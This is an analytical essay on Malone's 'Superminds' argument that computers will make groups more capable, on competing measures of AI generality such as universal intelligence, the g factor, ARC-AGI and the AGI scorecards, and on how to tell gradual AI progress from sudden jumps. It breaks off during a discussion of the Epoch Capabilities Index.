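# How general computer intelligence might become, and whether it would make groups of people and computers more capable

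## The claim that computers will make groups smarter

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to do things that its members could not do alone. Thomas Malone, a professor of management at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the founding director of its Center for Collective Intelligence, has focused much of his research on how to connect people and computers so that together they act more intelligently than any person, group or computer has before. In his book *Superminds* (2018), he argues that computers will make groups of people smarter, partly by linking the members to one another and partly by doing some of the thinking. According to the publisher's summary, artificially intelligent computers will strengthen groups by doing "increasingly complex kinds of thinking", though this will probably happen "more gradually than many people expect".

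### Groups come first

Malone starts from the idea that people achieve almost nothing alone. His examples in *How Human-Computer ‘Superminds’ Are Redefining the Future of Work* (2018), an article for MIT Sloan Management Review, include written language and a turkey sandwich, which takes one person to raise the turkey, another to grow the wheat and probably a third to drive the lorry. He points out that even Einstein built on a vast amount of earlier work by other people.

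Malone calls such a group a "supermind", which he defines as a group of individuals acting together in ways that seem intelligent. Whether a group seems intelligent depends on the goals an observer attributes to it, because Malone takes intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals, and an outsider often can't tell what goals a group has. For example, an observer may find a housing market very intelligent if they think its goal is to get houses to the highest bidders, but may not if they think its goal is to house everybody.

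In an interview also titled *Superminds*, with two Deloitte consultants (Guszcza and Schwartz, 2019), Malone extended the definition to groups made up only of computers, and also to bees, ants and bacteria. With a definition that broad, it is hard to dispute that groups do nearly everything. But that gives no reason to think that adding a computer to a group will help. For that, Malone needs a second argument, about what computers can and can't do.

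### Specialised and general intelligence

Malone distinguishes specialised intelligence, the ability to achieve specific goals in specific situations, from general intelligence, which means being able to achieve many different goals in many different situations. He describes the first as effectiveness and the second as versatility, and he thinks the second requires being good at learning new kinds of task. Both apply to groups as well as individuals. For example, a firm can be very good at making one product but very bad at switching to another.

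On his account, computers in 2018 had only specialised intelligence. Google's search engine could find news articles about baseball but couldn't write one about your son's Little League game. A Tesla could partly drive itself but couldn't pick a box off a warehouse shelf. IBM's Watson, which had beaten the best human players at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, couldn't play tic-tac-toe.

Malone anticipated the obvious objection that other programs could do all of those things. He answered that these were separate programs, and that any versatility they had together came from the people who wrote each one and then decided which to run in a given situation.

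He compared computers with a normal five-year-old, who in his view had more general intelligence than the most advanced computer of the day. The child could talk sensibly about far more topics than any single machine, and could also walk, pick up weirdly shaped objects and tell when people were happy, sad or angry.

People therefore supply the general intelligence, and machines supply knowledge and specialised skills that people lack. Malone adapted this idea from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, who described the mind as a "society" of many simple agents. In Malone's version, some of the agents are human. In the book excerpt that MIT published, he says we can build such mixed societies "long before we have general AI", and much of his case depends on that claim.

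One of Malone's examples is Stitch Fix, an online clothing retailer. Customers fill in a questionnaire about style, size and budget. Algorithms use the answers to pick out promising clothes, such as jeans that other customers with similar measurements kept. A human stylist then chooses the five items that go in the box, using information the algorithms can't yet handle, such as whether the customer is dressing for a baby shower or a business meeting. Malone writes that the combination serves customers better than either could alone, which may well be true, but he gives no figures for it.

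Malone's slogan is that we should stop thinking about "humans in the loop" and start thinking about "computers in the group". With a human in the loop, the computer does nearly everything and a person stands by in case something goes wrong. Malone would rather start with the groups that already do the work and ask where a computer would be useful, whether as a tool, an assistant, a peer or a manager. In medicine, he told Guszcza and Schwartz, an algorithm may come to diagnose better than most doctors, but people will still be in the room to gather the information, give some of the treatment and provide human sympathy. He expected people to remain better than computers at dealing with other people "for the foreseeable future", and also at physical work in unpredictable places, such as a plumber's work around the bottles under somebody's sink.

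### Five ways a group can decide

How groups work matters if computers are going to join them. Malone sorts groups by how they make decisions, and explains the scheme most clearly in *Superminds at Work* (Asian Management Insights, 2024).

- A hierarchy delegates its decisions to particular members, as a company does with its managers.
- A democracy votes.
- In a market, the group's decision is simply the combination of many agreements between buyers and sellers.
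- A community settles things by a kind of informal consensus that rests on shared norms.
- In an ecosystem the members with the most power get what they want, as when countries go to war.

Computers already had a place in all five. At Google, algorithms choose the results for each search, while people manage, train and maintain the algorithms. Some experiments in "liquid democracy" let citizens vote directly on the issues they care about and give their other votes to a proxy, which could be a computer. Programs trade alongside people in financial markets, and both bots and people edit Wikipedia. In ecosystems, computers shift the balance of power, sometimes in ways Malone considers bad, such as through killer robots.

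Most real situations mix several of these. The scheme is useful because it gives someone with a problem a list of things to try. For fake news, Malone suggested that we could leave the matter to markets (which he thought hadn't worked very well), have governments regulate it, or rely on respected organisations to rate the credibility of news sources. But we can't use the scheme to predict which kind of group gains most from having a computer in it, or whether a given group gains at all.

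### Connection underrated, AI overrated

Little of the optimism in *Superminds* depends on AI. Malone puts at least as much hope in "hyperconnectivity", or connecting people to one another, and often to computers, on a scale and in ways that were impossible before. Most of what people did with computers in 2018 was of this kind, including email, the web, social media and Wikipedia. The computers mainly moved information from the people who had made it to other people. In a passage from the book that Wladawsky-Berger quotes on his blog, Malone says that for the foreseeable future building more intelligent groups of people and computers will be "even more important than just creating better AI".

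Malone thinks we overestimate AI because a computer as smart as a person is easy to imagine but much harder to build. Science fiction is full of such computers, as he told Baskin in *In ‘Superminds,’ an argument for calm about robots, artificial intelligence, and jobs*. He thinks we underestimate hyperconnectivity because, although we have already connected billions of people, we struggle to imagine what they could do together.

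This explains how people might misjudge the two technologies, but it doesn't measure either of them. People can also fail to imagine what a new kind of AI will do just as easily as what a network will do. And connection doesn't reliably make groups smarter. In the 2024 interview, Malone grants that computers can make groups "more stupid", as when fake news sways voters, or when social media companies tune their feeds for advertising revenue and leave users addicted.

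### Language models, and what has changed since 2018

The argument's description of the machines has aged most, because of language models. A language model is a program that predicts which words come next in a text. During training, it predicts the next word in a passage, compares the prediction with the actual word, and slightly adjusts its internal numbers (its "parameters") to make similar predictions more accurate. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. To write, it predicts a word, adds it to the text and predicts again.

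An early example is GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020. It had 175 billion parameters and learned from roughly 500 billion words. Malone, Rus and Laubacher (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, noted that it could do a wide range of tasks for which nobody had explicitly trained it. They called it a step toward artificial general intelligence, meaning human-level AI. But they still forecast that human-level AI was probably many decades off, and that in the meantime AI would "steadily increase" the number of tasks that computers do faster, more cheaply or better than people.

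An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and memory, so that it can carry out many steps by itself. The model writes a command, ordinary software executes it, the result is added to the text the model is working from, and the model decides what to do next. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of scoring them, which researchers use to compare systems. Whether a system does equally well on tasks outside the benchmark is often disputed.

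One model can now write an essay, write and repair a program, prove a theorem and operate other software. In 2018 these tasks would have taken separate programs, where programs for them existed at all. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to prepare, uses the term "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. According to its summary, leading systems had by February 2026 reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, and agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The same systems still failed at some seemingly simple tasks. In 2018 Malone said no single computer could talk sensibly about as many topics as a five-year-old. By 2024 he was saying that OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT could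 hold intelligent conversations about "an amazing range of topics". The physical half of his comparison with a five-year-old is a separate matter, because a model doesn't learn to walk or pick up an oddly shaped toy by predicting text.

Malone answered the "other programs can do that" reply by saying that a person had to decide which program to run. Another, less obvious change is that an agent with a set of tools makes many of those decisions itself.

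### Three premises

Malone never set out his case as a numbered argument. What follows is a reconstruction from the book's summary and his articles:

1. The generality of machine intelligence will grow gradually.
2. As it grows, computers can take on more complex thinking inside groups.
3. Groups that include such computers become more capable.

Each of these can fail while the other two hold, so it is worth being clear about what failure would look like.

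Premise 1 concerns whether progress is gradual, meaning that it has no jumps that are large compared with the earlier trend. Gradual progress can still be very fast, so Malone could be right about this even if general AI arrives much sooner than the decades he expected. Groups would then still get a sequence of ever more capable computers, but they would have less time to learn how to work with each one. If machines instead went from narrow to general intelligence in a single leap, there would be hardly any period in which people supply the general intelligence and machines supply the special skills. The period "long before we have general AI" would then be one in which computers could do little of the complex thinking he had in mind.

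Premise 2 could be false even if machines become very general. A computer might be excellent at problems that come with all the necessary information but of little use in a team, because it doesn't know what the team agreed last week or which member to ask. It might also do the whole job so well by itself that there is no longer a group for it to join.

Premise 3 could fail because of the people. They might accept the computer's wrong answers, overrule its right ones, or spend longer checking its work than they saved by using it. Whether the premise holds also depends on what the group is compared with. Doing better than the same people without a computer is a fairly low standard, but Malone sets an extremely high one in his guiding question, which is about groups that outdo every person, group and computer so far.

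Malone and Yiftach Nagar trained algorithms to predict the next play in American football games and let them trade alongside humans in prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. Malone's 2018 slides on the book report that people and computers combined were more accurate than either alone. This result supports mixed groups, but predicting football plays is a very specialised task, so it is weak evidence about what happens when the computer in the group is a generalist.

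The premises are also in tension. Malone's main reason for keeping people in the group was that machines lacked general intelligence. If premise 1 is true and machines gain more of it each year, that reason gets weaker. In the 2024 interview he gives a different reason, that we will probably still want humans to set the goals and judge the results by human values, however much computers can do. That would be a good reason to keep people in charge of the group even if they did nothing to make it smarter.

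## What it means for a computer to have more or less general intelligence

Malone's claim that machines will become general gradually only makes sense if general intelligence comes in degrees. He defines it as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. This definition doesn't specify how wide the range must be, which goals count, or how to score a system that is brilliant at some things and hopeless at others. Researchers have answered these questions in several ways, and which of two systems is more general can depend on which sensible answer is used.

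### Every task a program could simulate

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and reduced them to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An "agent" is anything that acts, such as a person or a chess program. This definition is nearly the same as Malone's definition of general intelligence.

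They then expressed the sentence mathematically. At each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number that shows how well things are going, and the agent replies with an action. Almost any game, test or problem fits this format. In one example, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The best plan with fair coins is to guess one head every time, but if the coins are biased, a good player notices after a while and changes the guess.

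The universal intelligence of an agent is then:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ (upsilon) is its universal intelligence.
- $\mu$ is one environment. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
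- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of that environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- $\sum$ means that we add up the weighted rewards over every environment in $E$.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because they think a preference for simple explanations is part of intelligence. For example, when asked for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

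*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by performance across many environments, but rejects simplicity as a reason for giving some environments more weight. The weights also depend on the programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be longer in another. Legg and Hutter expect the difference to be small for reasonable languages, but a difference of ten bits in program length changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand.

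The formula distinguishes specialists from generalists. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because chess is a fairly complex environment, which gives it a small weight, and Deep Blue earns little reward in other environments. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learning program that records which actions have earned rewards after each observation and usually repeats the best one. That program would be terrible at chess, but it scores higher than Deep Blue because it picks up simple patterns in almost any environment.

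Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because nobody can calculate $K$. To show that a program is the shortest one for a job, you have to rule out every shorter program, but some of those run forever, and no general method can tell which ones. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on a practical substitute in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, but any such test can only try an agent on a finite sample of environments. We also don't know how well people would score. Legg and Hutter suggest that a human's score might not be that high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for handling signals from the human senses.

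So the formula is more useful for thinking about intelligence than for testing it. It describes a continuum on which the human level has no special status. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter. They place artificial general intelligence (AGI) at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and don't try to define the threshold more precisely.

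### The g factor in people and in models

Psychologists often use "general intelligence" in a different sense, to mean a factor they call *g*, which underlies scores on different kinds of mental tests. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on other kinds too. When many people take a set of tests, researchers can calculate the weighted average of the scores that captures the most variance, a measure of how much the people differ. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), that average typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance.

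The same analysis can be applied to AI by treating models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. *One Capability or Many* (2026) recounts a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac, who compared 591 language models on twelve tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Krakauer found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variance among 19 models on five benchmarks. On these figures, the general factor is stronger in language models than in people.

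The *g* factor describes how test-takers differ from one another. If it is strong, you can guess a model's score in programming fairly well from its score in mathematics. But a strong *g* factor doesn't imply that the models are very general, because it doesn't measure how many things they can do. If every model scored zero at folding laundry, the laundry test would show no differences between them and would drop out of the analysis.

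Krakauer gives other reasons for caution. Later models are better than early ones at everything, so some of the correlation just reflects their release dates. The models were also trained on overlapping text, and the companies that build them optimise for well-known benchmarks.

The factor may also be getting weaker. On a set of four benchmarks, Krakauer found that it accounted for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models from September 2024 onwards. "Reasoning" models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, arrived in the later period. The factor would weaken if these models improved much more at some tasks than at others. But the later group contains only four models, and Krakauer treats the result as provisional. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier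 study of 29 models that produced separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, rather than one dominant factor.

### How quickly a system learns something new

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The measure takes into account the scope of the tasks, how far they differ from what the system has met before, what it knew at the start, and how much experience it needed. Chollet thinks scores for what a system can already do are a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can raise skill at a particular task with enough training data. If two systems start with the same knowledge and learn to play a game equally well, but one needs ten games of practice and the other ten million, Chollet would call the first more intelligent.

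The commentary *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) treats efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but questions whether it is all we intuitively mean by the word. That seems right to me as a matter of ordinary usage. If one person learns quickly but can't yet do anything, and another learns slowly but can do a great deal, we would hesitate to call the first more capable.

In the first two versions of Chollet's test, ARC-AGI, the solver sees a few small coloured grids before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. In the interactive third version, the system enters an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions and has to explore, work out the goal and make a plan. This version scores systems on "action efficiency", the number of moves a system needs to solve an environment it has never seen (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). A system beats the benchmark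 if, on average across a set of private environments, it needs no more moves than people do.

Counting moves lets researchers compare machines with people, but the count doesn't reflect how much computing a system does between moves or whether it practised on thousands of similar games during training. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC tests, reports that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

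### Levels of performance and breadth

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) separates how well a system performs from how broad its abilities are. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists the levels of performance, which start at "No AI". An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system at least the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" system at least the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everybody.

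Each level comes in a narrow and a general version. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) reports that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is a "Virtuoso Narrow AI", while the general systems of about 2024 reach only "Emerging AGI". This distinction is useful because it stops people from treating an impressive result in one field as evidence of generality.

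However, the scheme grades performance much more finely than breadth. It classes a system as either narrow or general, which makes it hard to tell whether machines are gradually becoming more general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel made this criticism and proposed five degrees of generality instead, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered.

### Ten human abilities

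*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed scorecard. It defines AGI as an AI whose cognitive abilities at least match a well-educated adult's in range and level. It scores an AI on ten broad abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human cognitive abilities that psychologists built from about a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

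| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

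GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories, a combination that would be very strange in a person. Researchers often call this kind of ability profile "jagged", meaning that some abilities are very strong and others very weak compared with a person's. Storing long-term memories includes remembering the gist of a story and applying somebody's corrections consistently over time, both of which matter to anyone who works with the system for more than an afternoon.

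Hendrycks and colleagues scored only these two models. A later paper, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), still takes its figures for a frontier model from their table.

The total depends on several choices that the psychological theory doesn't settle. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) lists the weights, the way of adapting human tests to machines, and the rule for combining the scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. He imagines a system that scores 90% on speed and zero on memory storage. It would still get nine points towards AGI for its speed, even though it couldn't retain anything from one session to the next.

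### Two averages, two rankings

The rule for combining scores can change which system ranks higher. Hendrycks and colleagues in effect use the arithmetic mean, which adds the ten scores and divides by ten. An alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. A strong ability can make up for a weak one under the arithmetic mean, but mostly can't under the geometric mean, because a score close to zero makes the whole product small.

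Suppose we score two made-up systems out of 100 on each of ten abilities. The even system gets 50 on all of them, while the uneven one gets 62 on eight and 2 on the other two. We can then improve the uneven system by raising its eight strong abilities to 70 and leaving the weak ones at 2.

| System | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Even: ten scores of 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Uneven: eight of 62, two of 2 | 50 | 31 |
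| Uneven, improved: eight of 70, two of 2 | 56 | 34 |

The first two systems have the same arithmetic mean, but the even one has a much higher geometric mean. The improved system scores higher than the even one on the arithmetic mean but lower on the geometric mean. New measurements won't resolve this disagreement, because both formulas use the same data.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) applied both formulas to the ten abilities. GPT-5 got 58 on the arithmetic mean (one point more than in the original paper) and 16 on the geometric mean, while GPT-4 got 27 and 0. The 16 is partly an artefact of how Fourati handled zeros. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, so its true geometric mean is zero, but Fourati set a minimum of one millionth for every score. With a minimum a thousand times smaller, the 16 would fall to about 8.

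Fourati prefers to average over a family of formulas, from lenient to strict, which gives 7 for GPT-4 and 24 for GPT-5. He points out that GPT-5's best version got about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to the 24 than to the 58. But with so few models to compare, the match could easily be luck.

The choice of formula also affects whether progress looks gradual. Suppose a new version of GPT-5 scored 3 out of 10 on memory storage instead of 0 and was otherwise identical. Its arithmetic mean would rise only from 57 to 60, but its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54, so the same improvement would look like a breakthrough to somebody using the geometric mean.

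Which formula is fairer depends on what the machine is for. If it has to do a whole job by itself, one missing ability can stop it, so the geometric mean is more accurate. In a group, a colleague may make up for the missing ability, for example by keeping good notes for a machine that forgets everything overnight. The arithmetic mean may therefore be a better guide to how useful a machine is to a group, provided the group can tell which abilities the machine lacks.

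*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a profile of ten faculties instead of a single number. The faculties include learning, reasoning and social cognition. For each one, researchers would work out what percentage of people the system outperforms, using a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. The profile would show where a system is weak, but the paper only contains profiles of hypothetical systems. It argues that existing benchmarks aren't good enough to produce real ones, with large gaps in areas such as attention, learning and social cognition.

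### The claim that AGI has arrived

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had already called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them named a definition or a test. The society, which represents researchers in the field, also says that no test for AGI is generally accepted, so it compared the public evidence on Astra with a long list of tests that researchers have proposed.

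The best evidence for the claim comes from ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, found that Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. Astra scored 62.7% overall with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a different harness that preserves the model's reasoning between requests.

Burnell and colleagues would test the complete system, including its tools, because that is what people use. On their approach, Astra's higher score is legitimate, but it is the score of Astra and the harness together. They admit that this approach has an odd consequence, a bit like concluding that a person has become more intelligent because you gave them a calculator. ARC Prize also warns that even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 isn't proof of AGI.

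The other definitions support the claim less. Universal intelligence has no threshold, and the *g* factor describes a population of models, so it can't be used to determine whether one model is general. To count as "Competent AGI" on the Levels scheme, Astra would have to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. We can't convert these scores into percentiles without knowing how skilled adults do on the same tasks.

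The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues is the strictest, because it requires full marks on all ten abilities. A system that already has all 10 points for mathematics can't raise its score by getting better at mathematics. If Astra still scored zero for memory storage, as GPT-5 did, its total couldn't exceed 90.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of such claims, responded to Huang by citing a test he had devised with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. The test also requires breadth. It consists of ten very different tasks, and Marcus and Brundage would take success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality.

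The AGI Society's comparison showed many gaps in the evidence. Its table lists only evidence from earlier GPT models for two tests: Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers can't explain. The society also notes that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

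It also gives a reason not to credit Astra with another model's work. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had produced the proof and that Astra had helped to formalise and check it. Crediting Astra with the proof would be the "other programs can do that" reply, which Malone rejected in 2018.

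On this evidence, the claim that Astra is AGI is unproven. It is plausible if AGI is defined loosely, with an emphasis on solving unfamiliar problems, but much harder to defend if AGI requires human-level ability in every area. Genewein and colleagues, whose report cites mathematical results OpenAI published in 2026, describe current models as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough".

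### The five-year-old again

Malone's comparison between computers and a five-year-old covered several abilities, and computers have not caught up on all of them. They are now ahead in conversation and general knowledge. GPT-5 scored 9 out of 10 for general knowledge on a scale where 10 represents a well-educated adult, far above what any five-year-old would score.

It is harder to say whether machines are better than a child at telling when somebody is happy, sad or angry. This skill is part of social cognition, one of the areas that Burnell and colleagues think lack good tests.

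The child still learns language from far less material. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, note that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while language models train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. By Chollet's definition, this counts strongly in the child's favour. It is consistent with Astra's efficient play on ARC-AGI-3, because a system can need very few moves in a new game after an enormous amount of earlier training. Legg and Hutter consider a similar question, whether a child is as intelligent as an adult, and conclude that the answer depends on how much time you allow for learning.

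The physical part of the comparison has held up best. Margondai and colleagues cite Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which reports that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. This suggests that machines are still poor at acting in messy, unpredictable surroundings, where Malone expected people to keep their advantage. The figure doesn't directly compare robots with children, though, and a five-year-old would also fail at many household tasks.

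Most definitions of AGI don't require physical abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs. A machine could therefore score 100 out of 100 on their scale and still be unable to fix a leaking pipe. Morris and colleagues accept that physical abilities make a system more general, but they don't treat them as necessary.

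## What counts as gradual progress, and what the measurements show

If general intelligence comes in degrees, we can plot it over time. Malone expected it to rise more gradually than many people thought. But people who disagree about whether AI progress is gradual or sudden are often answering different questions, and someone can be right about one and wrong about another.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

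- How many years does it take to get from one level of ability to another?
- Does ability ever jump, compared with its own earlier trend?
- Is there a threshold at which a machine becomes general?
- Does society change as soon as the machines do?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified AI "takeoffs" by speed. In a takeoff, AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, a slow takeoff in his scheme lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

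CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, calls a takeoff continuous if each improvement is about what you would expect from the last few, and discontinuous if ability jumps in a way that breaks that pattern. It gives GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 as an example of continuous progress.

Malone's claim is best read as being about jumps. Progress is "gradual" if it has no jumps that are large compared with the earlier trend, and "sudden" otherwise. Gradual progress can still be fast. The blog Astral Codex Ten compares such progress to Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away, but skiing down would still be dangerous.

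Steady progress can still cross a threshold for generality. A machine's memory might improve gradually, for example, until one day it remembers well enough to hold down a job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between what AI can do, whether anybody has deployed it, and whether it has transformed society. Years can pass between one stage and the next.

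### How to measure a jump

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an exact test for jumps. It measures how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, came at once:

$$J = \frac{y_2 - y_1}{r} - (t_2 - t_1)$$

- $J$ is the size of the jump in years.
- $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the previous record and the new one.
- $r$ is the earlier rate of progress per year.
- $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the dates of the two records.

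Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and somebody now reaches 800. That is 100 years of progress at the old rate in 5 years, so the jump puts the record 95 years ahead of the trend.

AI Impacts counts a jump of 10 to 100 years of progress as a moderate discontinuity and a jump of 100 years or more as a large one. It calls a discontinuity "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new record breaks with it. It doesn't count a point with fewer than two earlier ones, because there is no trend to compare it with. If two records in a row come early, it starts a new, faster trend and judges later records against that.

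AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) applied the test to 38 historical trends, most of which the group picked because they looked likely to contain jumps. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive. The two AI trends in the collection had no jumps close to that size. AlexNet, the 2012 program that set off the boom in neural networks, was less than ten years ahead of the trend in image recognition, and the best chess programs never jumped ahead by ten years between 1984 and 2018.

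An estimate of how far ahead of its time a technology was can depend heavily on which curve we think the earlier data followed. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they had been growing hyperbolically, along a curve that gets steeper faster.

### Christiano's test

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test based on economic output instead. As AI Impacts quotes it, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. The takeoff would therefore be slow if the world economy grew by 20% a year for four years and then by 100%, but fast if it grew by only 5% a year before the 100% jump.

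We can't apply this test yet. World output grows by roughly 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years, so neither kind of doubling has happened.

The test also combines technology with its effects on society. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. Even if the AI part speeds up smoothly, it barely affects total output while it is small, and later dominates it. The takeoff would then be fast in economic terms even though the technology improved gradually. The same could happen if firms left capable machines unused for years and then all bought them at once. Malone's claim is about the machines themselves, so AI Impacts' test is more relevant to it.

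### The Epoch Capabilities Index

To use that test, we need to measure how capable AI is over several years. A single benchmark can't cover the whole period, because early models score near zero on hard benchmarks and later ones score near 100% on easy ones. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combined nearly 40 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

This works because many models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks. Suppose model A scores 80% on an easy benchmark and 20% on a hard one, and model B, tested only on the hard one, scores 50%. We can infer that B is more able than A and would score more than 80% on the easy benchmark. With enough overlap, a computer can estimate the difficulty of every benchmark and the ability of every model at the same time.

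Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives a formula of this kind for a similar index of mathematical ability:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

- $\theta_i$ is the ability of model $i$.
- $b_j$ is the difficulty of question $j$.
- $a_j$ is how sharply question $j$ separates strong models from weak ones.
- $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

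A model has a 50% chance of answering correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty. If the questions given to A and B separated stronger models from weaker ones equally well, the formula would predict a score of 94% for B on the easy benchmark.

The units of the ECI are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Globaia, a site that republishes the data, explains that only the difference between two models' scores is meaningful. Epoch also refits the whole index when it adds models or benchmarks, so old scores can change by a few points. AI Impacts' test works well with arbitrary units because it divides a gain in points by a rate in points per year, so the points cancel.

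Like the *g* factor, the index can't reflect abilities that none of its benchmarks cover.

### What happened in 2024

The biggest candidate for a jump came in the second half of 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. In Epoch AI's data of September 2026, the record score rose from 130.0 in June 2024 to 142.7 in December, a gain of 12.7 points. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the rate of progress before April 2024 at about 8 points a year. At that rate, the same gain would have taken about 1.6 years instead of half a year.

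| Record | Date | ECI | Gain | Years of progress at 8 points a year | Years elapsed | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 | | | | |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| **June to December** | | | **12.7** | **1.6** | **0.5** | **1.1** |

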